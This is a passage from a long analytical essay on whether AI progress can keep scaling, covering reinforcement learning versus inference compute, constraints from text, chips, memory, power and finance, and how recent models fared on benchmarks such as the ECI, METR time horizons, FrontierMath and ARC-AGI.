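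Even if RL only makes existing abilities more reliable, higher accuracy on each step of a task with many steps can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. Someone who needs the whole task done would then have gained a new ability, even though a researcher who tested single steps would say that RL had brought out an existing one.

### Who pays for longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once, but inference costs money every time the model is used. Ord tried to separate the contribution of RL from that of longer answers in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, an earlier essay from the same month. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the version of Sonnet 3.5 that he took to be its base. The first column of figures gives his estimate of the gain at an equal number of tokens, and the second gives the further gain from letting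 the RL-trained model write more.

| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first of these tests, the longer answers used up to 30 times as many tokens. The estimates depend on one pair of models, and Ord had to assume that the newer model was built on the older one. RL is also partly responsible for the results in the second column, because it trained the model to use long reasoning.

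Ord's second argument is that RL itself scales badly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times the inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, raising the score from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the RL compute. The training curve for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, is roughly consistent with this.

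Companies have so far been able to scale up RL without greatly increasing total training computation because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much computation as pretraining, a tenfold increase adds less than 10% to the total. Once the two are equal, a tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 suggested that the company had reached this point by July 2025. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase at the other leading companies before further RL scaling greatly increased their total computation. He estimated that a gain as large as the one between successive GPT generations would require about a million times more RL computation, which nobody could supply.

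Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply from a research group that tracks trends in AI, accepts that RL gains come largely with longer outputs but disputes that the added cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same level. Because GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only roughly threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that such costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate large ones tend to be brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate how well they do.

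Epoch AI also distrusts the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the computation axes of its o1 charts, so Ord was comparing slopes estimated from a few points. Better training methods can also change the slope. The best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues had more than twice the slope of a common older one. If the slope in Ord's charts doubled, his 10,000 would become 100, and RL would scale as well as inference. But the study's runs were much smaller than OpenAI's, so the comparison shows that Ord's figure could be far off but doesn't provide a better one.

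*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) has the most systematic price data, combining test results with the prices that providers charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, but the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, depending on the test. Although tokens became cheaper, new records required many more of them or a larger model.

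The share of progress that came from higher spending varied by test. On GPQA Diamond, scores improved only about half as fast once Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test constant. On AIME, cost made much less difference, and a model costing $0.10 to test could match what a $1.00 model had scored about three months earlier. This is compatible with Ord's 92% for a similar test, because he compared tokens between two models, while Gundlach and colleagues compared dollars across dozens of models over a year and a half. Long reasoning may first make a score possible, and better training may then make it cheaper to achieve. Gundlach and colleagues' data on software engineering were too sparse to establish that prices had fallen at all.

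Epoch AI is right that the cost of any particular ability falls over time, and Ord is right that costs at the frontier keep growing. Some of that growth is harmless. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models also use more computation because they take on larger tasks. A model that runs for a day to do a month's work may cost a lot per question but little for the amount of work it does. The growth is worrying when a model needs ever more tokens for tasks of the same size, because each improvement then costs more without being worth more.

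### Beyond mathematics and code

If RL only improved the skills it trained, developers would need a way to grade every kind of work. There is some evidence that RL also improves other skills. All twenty of the RL models that Yang examined had trained on competition mathematics, and physics made up 1% or less of the RL training for nearly all of those whose developers disclosed their data. Sixteen of the twenty started from models that already finished nearly all their answers within the token limit. These sixteen all became more accurate on physics, by about 3 percentage points on average. On competition mathematics, the gain was about 8 points by a slightly different measure. Some of what the models learned was therefore general, but much of it was not.

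Sun and colleagues varied more carefully how much the test problems differed from the training problems. They trained models to write programs that simulate a bouncing ball. The models did fairly well on harder versions of familiar problems, and on problems that combined skills they had practised separately, such as simulating a rotating container and a rotating object. They did badly when a problem required a different idea, such as recognising that a special starting position makes the ball keep repeating the same path. This weakness matters most to people who hope RL will lead to original research.

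Both studies tested transfer only to other problems that a program can grade, so they don't show whether RL on mathematics makes a model better at planning a legal case or choosing a research topic. To train such skills directly, a developer has to replace automatic grading with a judge, as in RLHF. RL then reinforces whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake, and long training gives the model more opportunity to find such answers. According to Epoch AI, companies have put much of their effort since o3 into applying RL to new domains. That will widen the range of work that models do well, but it would be weak evidence for general transfer, because the gains in each new domain may come from training on that domain.

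### Scaling or a new method?

Reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable answers was a new method at first, in that it added a training stage for the same network. OpenAI then scaled it up, using more than ten times as much RL computation for o3 as for o1. Producing a longer chain of thought is also scaling if the model has already learned to use one. The models were still transformers that generated one token at a time, so these experiments give no example of progress that needed a different design.

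Reinforcement learning (RL) gave developers something else to scale up after pretraining had become expensive, which is the role Alexander sees for new paradigms in general. For a given model and set of problems, the gains from RL seem to level off sooner than those from pretraining. Continued progress with RL therefore depends on larger base models, new problems and better training recipes as well as more computation.

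## Estimates of how long data, chips, power and money can keep growing

The experiments show roughly how much language models would improve with a hundred times more computation. Whether developers can get that much depends on supplies of text, chips, electricity and money, which are growing at very different rates.

### Text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimated how much public text people have written and when language models would use it all. In the paper's 2024 revision, they inferred the number of pages in Google's index from how often common words appear in search results. They multiplied this by the average amount of text on a page in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and got about 500 trillion tokens. They removed duplicates and text too poor to train on, then counted the rest several times because a model can learn from repeated text.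 This gave a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, training sets would become as large as this stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers kept training small models on extra text.

Llama 3, released in 2024, was reportedly trained on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the estimated stock of text. If computation grows fivefold a year and training sets grow with the square root of computation, training sets will grow about 2.2-fold a year and reach the size of the stock in about 3.7 years, around the end of 2027. A stock ten times larger would delay this by less than three years. The forecast therefore depends less on the size of the web than on whether developers keep enlarging their training sets at the same pace.

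RL has given developers a reason to put a smaller share of their computation into pretraining. If RL takes half of a training budget, pretraining needs about 30% less text, which would delay running out by only about five months. But if RL takes most of the further growth in computation, the stock of text could last much longer. Villalobos and colleagues also expected help from synthetic data, which is text that models write for training. Like RL, it works best where software can check the answers. Where software can't, a model's mistakes can end up in the next model's training data. Images and video offer much more material, but it is unclear how much they improve reasoning in text. The leading companies don't publish what their training sets contain, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them has already run out of public text.

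### Computation

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years (log 100 / log 5). It would take 3.3 years if computation grew fourfold a year, and about five years if it grew 2.5-fold.

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released that year. In July, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (Epoch AI, 2026) acknowledges that Epoch AI's researchers have had little data on closed models since early 2025. The fivefold trend is well supported up to then, but for 2026 it is largely an extrapolation.

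Part of the past growth in training compute came from longer training runs. Epoch AI's *Longest training run* estimates that the duration of frontier runs has grown 1.4 times a year, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. If that trend continues, companies will reach the limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year unless developers used enough extra chips to compensate.

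### Chips and memory

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run's share of new chips would double every year.

The leading developers can keep adding computation faster than the world total grows for a while, because they use only part of the world's supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of operating AI computation at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together had less than half. In its illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% and grow a third faster than the world total, which gives them about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. They also have to divide their chips between training and serving customers, whose demand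 for tokens was growing much faster than supply in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

The clearest warnings of 2026 concerned high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. In October, CNews' *Тотальный дефицит памяти продолжится не менее двух лет* (2026) reported that Samsung had already allocated all of its 2027 output of HBM4, the current generation. Samsung expects the shortage to worsen in 2027 and last into 2028, because the next generations of HBM need larger chips with more layers and factories are already switching from ordinary memory to HBM. SK Hynix, a rival manufacturer, expects demand to exceed supply through 2030, although TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026) points out that memory makers have an interest in talking up future profits.

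Samsung's customers have made long-term agreements that cover 60% to 70% of its production capacity, which is better evidence of future demand than a seller's forecast. But shortages in the memory industry can turn into gluts, and *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of overcapacity. So far, scarce memory has slowed the growth of the chip supply but not stopped it. Forecasts to 2030 depend most on whether manufacturers trust demand enough to build new factories, and how quickly they build them.

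### Power and building time

The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit. The largest sites now draw close to a gigawatt, enough for roughly a million American homes. The record for capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, it would rise about elevenfold in two years, which is about how long a gigawatt-scale site takes to build. A company that wants to hold the record in two years would therefore have to start now on a site with about eleven times the capacity of the largest in operation.

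Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth must slow because larger sites take longer to build. Its estimate of late 2029 or 2030 for one example, Meta's Hyperion, looks too pessimistic, because Epoch AI now expects the site to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028.

Epoch AI projected in April 2025 that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 9 gigawatts, and considered power more likely to run short than chips or capital, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. The projection assumes a single site. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that only about a third of AI's electricity goes to training, and the rest to experiments and inference. Inference is easy to spread across many sites, and developers can also divide a training run between several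 sites, though this takes extra coordination.

Completed grid connections are still hard to get. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists large power connections and finished interconnection work among the scarce assets that led Anthropic to work with several site developers at once. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion. The company blamed delays at outside suppliers of computing capacity and said it had not changed its overall plans, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026).

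### Money

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Their guidance for the full year adds up to between $720 billion and $740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this money goes on chips and data centres. Bank of America's estimate for 2027 is as high as $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

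Most of these companies can no longer cover the cost from their existing business. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow (what remains after running costs and investment) of minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier.

The AI developers' own revenue is growing fast from a much smaller base. Anthropic's figures come from the filing for its share sale, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). OpenAI has published no comparable accounts, so its figures come from press reports that rely on unnamed sources, including PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) and The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to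 $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

| | Anthropic (company filing) | OpenAI (unnamed sources) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Spending ahead | about $895 billion in committed purchases and leases, $69.8 billion of it due within 12 months | cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 |

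Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are not fully comparable, because Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners and OpenAI counts only its share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). The Financial Times put OpenAI's operating loss higher, at $13.5 billion, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026).

At the third quarter's rate, the two companies together would take in about $108 billion a year, or 15% of what the four large companies plan to invest in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because the four also use their data centres for advertising, search and other customers, and the equipment lasts for several years. Anthropic's accounts are more encouraging, because its revenue has grown faster than its spending on computation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026)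 reports that the company spent $2.33 billion on computation in the first half of 2025, twice its revenue. In the first half of 2026 it spent $8.95 billion, or 55% of its revenue.

Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate, so they make sense only if its revenue keeps growing to several times that rate. OpenAI reportedly expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), but its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

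In August, Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit. In the largest deal, investors lent $34.5 billion for chips that Anthropic would lease, and the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The remaining $4.5 billion had no such support and would be repaid only after the rest. Investors charged 8.5% interest on it, compared with 5.75% on most of the supported debt. Lenders therefore accepted some direct risk on an AI developer, but most of the money depended on the promise from Broadcom, which profits from the chip sale.

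### When one input stops growing

If text runs out, larger models still help for a time. Suppose a developer had a hundred times Chinchilla's computation but only its 1.4 trillion tokens of text, and used all the extra computation to train a larger model. Under the formula Hoffmann and colleagues published, the loss would fall 54% as far as it would if the text grew too, or 74% as far with the corrected constants. A second hundredfold increase in computation would help only about a fifth as much as the first. These estimates leave out repeated text, synthetic data and RL, all of which would reduce the effect of the text shortage.

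If computation stopped growing, models would still improve through better methods. Genewein and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency. Combined with fivefold yearly growth in computation, this is equivalent to fifteenfold growth each year. Better methods alone would give threefold growth, or about 40% of the pace measured in doublings. The true figure is probably lower, since researchers need computation for the experiments that lead to better methods.

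If spending stopped growing, computation would still grow, though more slowly, because companies would add chips every year and each new generation would deliver more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has improved 49% a year since 2023. If spending on each new training run stayed flat and this trend held, a hundredfold increase in training computation would take 11.5 years instead of 2.9.

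### Can growth continue to 2030?

Epoch AI has made the most detailed case that scaling can continue. Its *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined whether power, chips, data or the delays in passing signals between chips would stop training computation from growing fourfold a year. Its *AI in 2030* later concluded that existing trends in computation, investment, data, hardware and energy could all feasibly continue until 2030. Much of what has happened since supports this. Customers have ordered memory years ahead, and Anthropic's share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, even though technology stocks had fallen weeks earlier. The leading developers can also still take a larger share of the world's chips.

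The opposing case is that fivefold growth can't last because developers started with small budgets, short training runs and a small share of the chip supply, and the room to expand each is limited. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training computation will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029, with natural text running out at about the same time. At that rate, a scale-up like that of the six years after ChatGPT's launch would take 20 to 25 years. There are also signs of weaker demand. In May, Epoch AI noted that the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year, but by early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

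The projected cost of scaling supports the sceptics' case for the end of the decade. Epoch AI itself calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. With chips improving 49% a year, investment would reach about $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $19 trillion in 2030, or nearly a fifth of today's world output. Only an economy that AI had already transformed could pay that. Even growth of 2.5 times a year would take spending to nearly $5 trillion in 2030. Companies have already ordered much of what they need for growth into 2028, but a slowdown after that is likely unless revenue rises far more than it has so far.

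## The record of released models

Companies keep buying chips because each round of spending has so far brought better models. The improvement is hard to quantify because every measure of progress eventually stops working, usually when the best models get nearly everything right.

### Three trends

A benchmark, or standard set of test questions, is often too easy for new models within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining several dozen benchmarks on one scale. Ho and colleagues, who set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), model each result as

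score = σ(α · (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1. Fitting all the results together lets researchers compare two models that were never run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. The scale assigns 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

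Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without long reasoning. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, and OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra reached 167 that September, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5, which came out thirteen months earlier, so the rise was slightly faster than the trend.

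The index doesn't show what work a model with 14 more points can do. It is also imprecise at the top. Fable 5's 90% interval of 159 to 166 includes the scores of GPT-5.5 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, so the index can't reliably rank the four.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives models the same tasks and fits a curve of success rate against the time people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the 50% horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though METR later cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In March 2025, METR had reported that the horizon doubled about every seven months. At that rate, it would have risen from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February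 2025 to a little over three hours a year later. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

The 12-hour horizon is for a 50% chance of success. At 80% success, Opus 4.6's horizon was 1 hour 10 minutes, and the same fitted curve implies 95% success only on tasks of about five minutes. The tasks are also self-contained and most are scored automatically, unlike a lot of office work. By May 2026 METR was running out of long tasks. It reported a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview and considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

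FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. The best model solved about 5% of the original 50 problems at launch in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, later found errors in 42% of the problems across all FrontierMath tiers and published a corrected Tier 4 of 43 problems in June 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version in September, according to Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, and Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The corrections can explain only a small part of a rise that large.

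OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has had access to many of the problems, which is a reason to treat its scores with care. But Epoch AI kept some problems back, and a model that missed only one must have solved nearly all of those. The remaining limitation is the format, since a problem with a single checkable answer doesn't test whether a model can choose a worthwhile question or write a proof that other mathematicians can follow.

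### ARC-AGI, a test built to resist scaling

François Chollet, then a Google researcher, published the first ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. He argued that a high score on an ordinary test may only reflect how much a system has practised, and that intelligence is how efficiently a system learns something new. If he was right, models that had memorised more text would do no better on puzzles unlike anything in that text.

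Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one public example, the first grid contains scattered green lines, some of which form closed loops. The second grid is the same except that the inside of every loop is yellow. Most people see the rule within seconds.

For years, language models did poorly on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that Chollet designed to resist memorization. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o reached only 5% after four years of much larger training runs. Then, in December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% at about $20 a puzzle, and 88% with 172 times as much inference compute. Earlier scaling had barely raised the score, so the likely cause was the reinforcement learning stage that taught o3 to reason at length. But OpenAI had also trained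 o3 on three-quarters of the public practice puzzles, so the model had seen this kind of puzzle before, though not the ones in the test.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules or use symbols whose meaning is defined within the puzzle. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small video games without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

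| Version | Best model near the start | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | below 10% | 95% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* gives Fable 5.1 a score of 90% on ARC-AGI-2. The starting score on ARC-AGI-3 is the best evidence in the series for the sceptics. By Anthropic's figures, Opus 4.6 had solved about 69% of ARC-AGI-2, yet it scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, which consists of games that ordinary people could play. So whatever it had learned about abstract puzzles hardly carried over to the new format.

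### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from the same model, tested with two different harnesses, the software that manages a model's memory, tools and attempts during a test. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, explains the difference in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps the hidden reasoning behind its earlier moves, and software compacts the older part of the conversation when it gets too long.

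In the first condition, a player that works out on move 40 that a lever rotates a bridge must write this down or discover it again later. Astra's notes were good, but they still lost a lot of information. It invented a shorthand for the positions of objects, the rules and its next planned moves, which ARC Prize describes as a compact symbolic world model. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with notes alone. On the games it solved under both conditions, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

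The Standard score is better for comparing companies, because every model plays under the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra in eight weeks. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported in July that the same two memory features tripled Sol's score. If that ratio held on ARC Prize's test games, Sol would have scored about 23% with those features, and most of Astra's lead came from the model.

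The 99.9% result is more informative about whether systems built on LLMs can do this sort of task at all, because the human players also remembered what they had been thinking a moment before, and the adapter contains nothing specific to these games. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and with the adapter Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines in this way.

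The result weakens the claim that present methods can't produce a system that explores, forms a model of an unfamiliar environment and plans with it. It is weaker evidence about continual learning, because Astra's parameters don't change during a game. Two months earlier, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had introduced a benchmark based on a complex board game, and models struggled to improve at the game over repeated attempts. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which real problems often lack.

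No one outside OpenAI knows how much Astra was trained on similar games, either. ARC Prize keeps the test games off the web, but it publishes others, and a developer can make thousands more in the same style. If Astra was trained on those, the result would still be impressive, but, as with o3, the model would have mastered a new format after training on something like it.

### From test scores to work

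Kearns's Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), examines when a benchmark score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure. Models may have seen the questions in training (contamination). Companies may publish only their best results, answer keys contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift a score considerably. Averaging many benchmarks cancels some of these errors, but not those that all the benchmarks share, such as a bias toward tasks with short, checkable answers.

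The choice of tests can also determine which model ranks higher. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* compares three editions of an index that the firm Artificial Analysis published in a single week of September 2026. Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61 in the first and by 57 to 55 in the second, and they tied at 53 in the third. Neither model had changed, but the firm had swapped some of the tests and raised the share of hidden questions from 20% to 45%.

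Comparisons in company announcements need similar care. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and claimed a lead of 5.5 points over Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* notes that Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered only 113 and used a different reasoning setting. The comparison with OpenAI's own previous flagship is probably safer, and it shows a saving that is more striking than the gain in ability. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 5.2 points more than GPT-6 Astra, released two and a half months earlier, at less than a third of the cost.

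Models score lower on tests of real work. Jones (2025) reported in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that in October 2025 the best AI agent completed 2.5% of a set of freelance projects to a standard that a reasonable client would accept. A year later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee. One small research organisation is a narrow sample, and a model that falls short of an employee can still be very useful to one. Even so, a model can lead the ECI, which combines dozens of benchmarks, without being able to replace Epoch AI's employees.

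### How past predictions fared

Predictions of a stall have a poor record. Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. Chollet and Mike Knoop launched a prize for ARC-AGI in June 2024 on the grounds that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. That December, o3 scored above 75% on the benchmark. In August 2025, after a lukewarm reception for GPT-5, Cal Newport asked in the *New Yorker* what would follow if AI didn't get much better than this. The best ECI score rose 12 points over the next ten months.

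Some of these sceptics were right about narrower points. Marcus also correctly predicted in late 2022 that GPT-4 would still make things up and would not be AGI. Chollet and Knoop could fairly say that o3 contained a new idea, in that it added a training stage. Sutskever made the best sceptical forecast, telling Reuters in November 2024 that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. Three months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest pretrained model at the time. It scored 9 points higher than GPT-4o on the ECI but 5 points lower than o1, which had come out earlier. "Levelled off" was too strong, but Sutskever was right that the larger gains would come from something other than scaling up pretraining.

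Predictions of imminent AGI have been no more accurate. In April 2024, Elon Musk expected AI to be smarter than the smartest human by about the end of 2025. Altman wrote in January 2025 that agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce, and the 2.5% result on freelance projects dates from that October. Amodei was more careful, writing in October 2024 that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields could arrive as early as 2026 or take much longer. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, considers a much lower standard in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, from late 2026. His standard is being as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks one can do on a computer. He concludes that Fable 5.2 "almost" meets it, with gaps that are no longer simple errors.

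People tend to remember the forecasts that failed most visibly, so a few famous ones can't establish which camp is better calibrated. In those famous cases, though, forecasters underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests with a clear score. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, expected the hardest of the original FrontierMath problems to resist AI for at least several years. Less than two years later, Astra had solved nearly all the problems in a harder tier. Optimists wrongly assumed that models' ability to work independently would improve as quickly as their scores.

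### What produced the gains

Better models don't always need larger training runs. Epoch AI estimated in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (September 2025) that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than it had used for GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scored 12 points higher on the ECI. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI could gain more from extra RL on a smaller base model than from another huge pretraining run. OpenAI was still scaling up RL and the length of the model's reasoning, however, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training computation again.

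Open-weight models allow a closer look at that added stage. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the base model of V3, which it had released a month earlier. R1 scored 139.7 on the ECI, compared with 133.1 for V3. In July 2025, Alibaba released two versions of the same 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The version that reasons at length scored 144.8, and the other scored 139.0. Models without long reasoning took a year to gain about 6 points. Part of the reasoning versions' advantage comes from the extra tokens they use, which the index doesn't account for.

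The acceleration in the ECI fits this account only loosely. Epoch AI finds that the index grew 90% faster from April 2024 and connects this with the rise of reasoning models, although OpenAI didn't release the first one until September. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% around October, which fits the account better.

Researchers have also tried to measure the contribution of better methods directly. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to pretrain a model to a given level halves every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. That range corresponds to a yearly gain of 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. They repeated the exercise with the index in December 2025 and got higher but broadly consistent figures. If computation grows fivefold a year, the 2024 range implies that better methods supplied between 27% and 51% of progress, measured in doublings.

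Such percentages assume that methods and computation contribute separately, but Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that they don't. They started from an estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then trained small models with particular innovations removed and measured how much more computation the models needed without each one. All the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature added less than another tenfold, which left most of the estimated 22,000-fold gain unexplained.

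Gundlach and colleagues found much of the rest when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. The transformer's loss fell faster as computation grew, so its advantage increased with scale. For example, if an LSTM needs C^1.2 units of computation to match a transformer that uses C, the transformer is 16 times more efficient at a million units and 250 times more efficient at a trillion, even though its design is the same. Including this effect, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

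Both sides can cite this result. The transformer, introduced in 2017, contributed more than all the other improvements in the study combined, which supports those who think another new design could matter enormously. But it would have helped little without scaling, and the study's period ends in 2023, before reinforcement learning on checkable tasks became a major source of progress.

Sara Hooker, formerly head of research at the AI company Cohere, takes the case against scale furthest in *On the slow death of scaling* (2025). She argues that the link between computation and performance is weakening, since small recent models often beat much larger old ones, and that better data, later training stages and inference now offer larger gains than added scale. On the ECI, for example, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, released in April 2024, scored 116, while Falcon-180B, released the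 previous September, scored 112 after about five times as much training computation.

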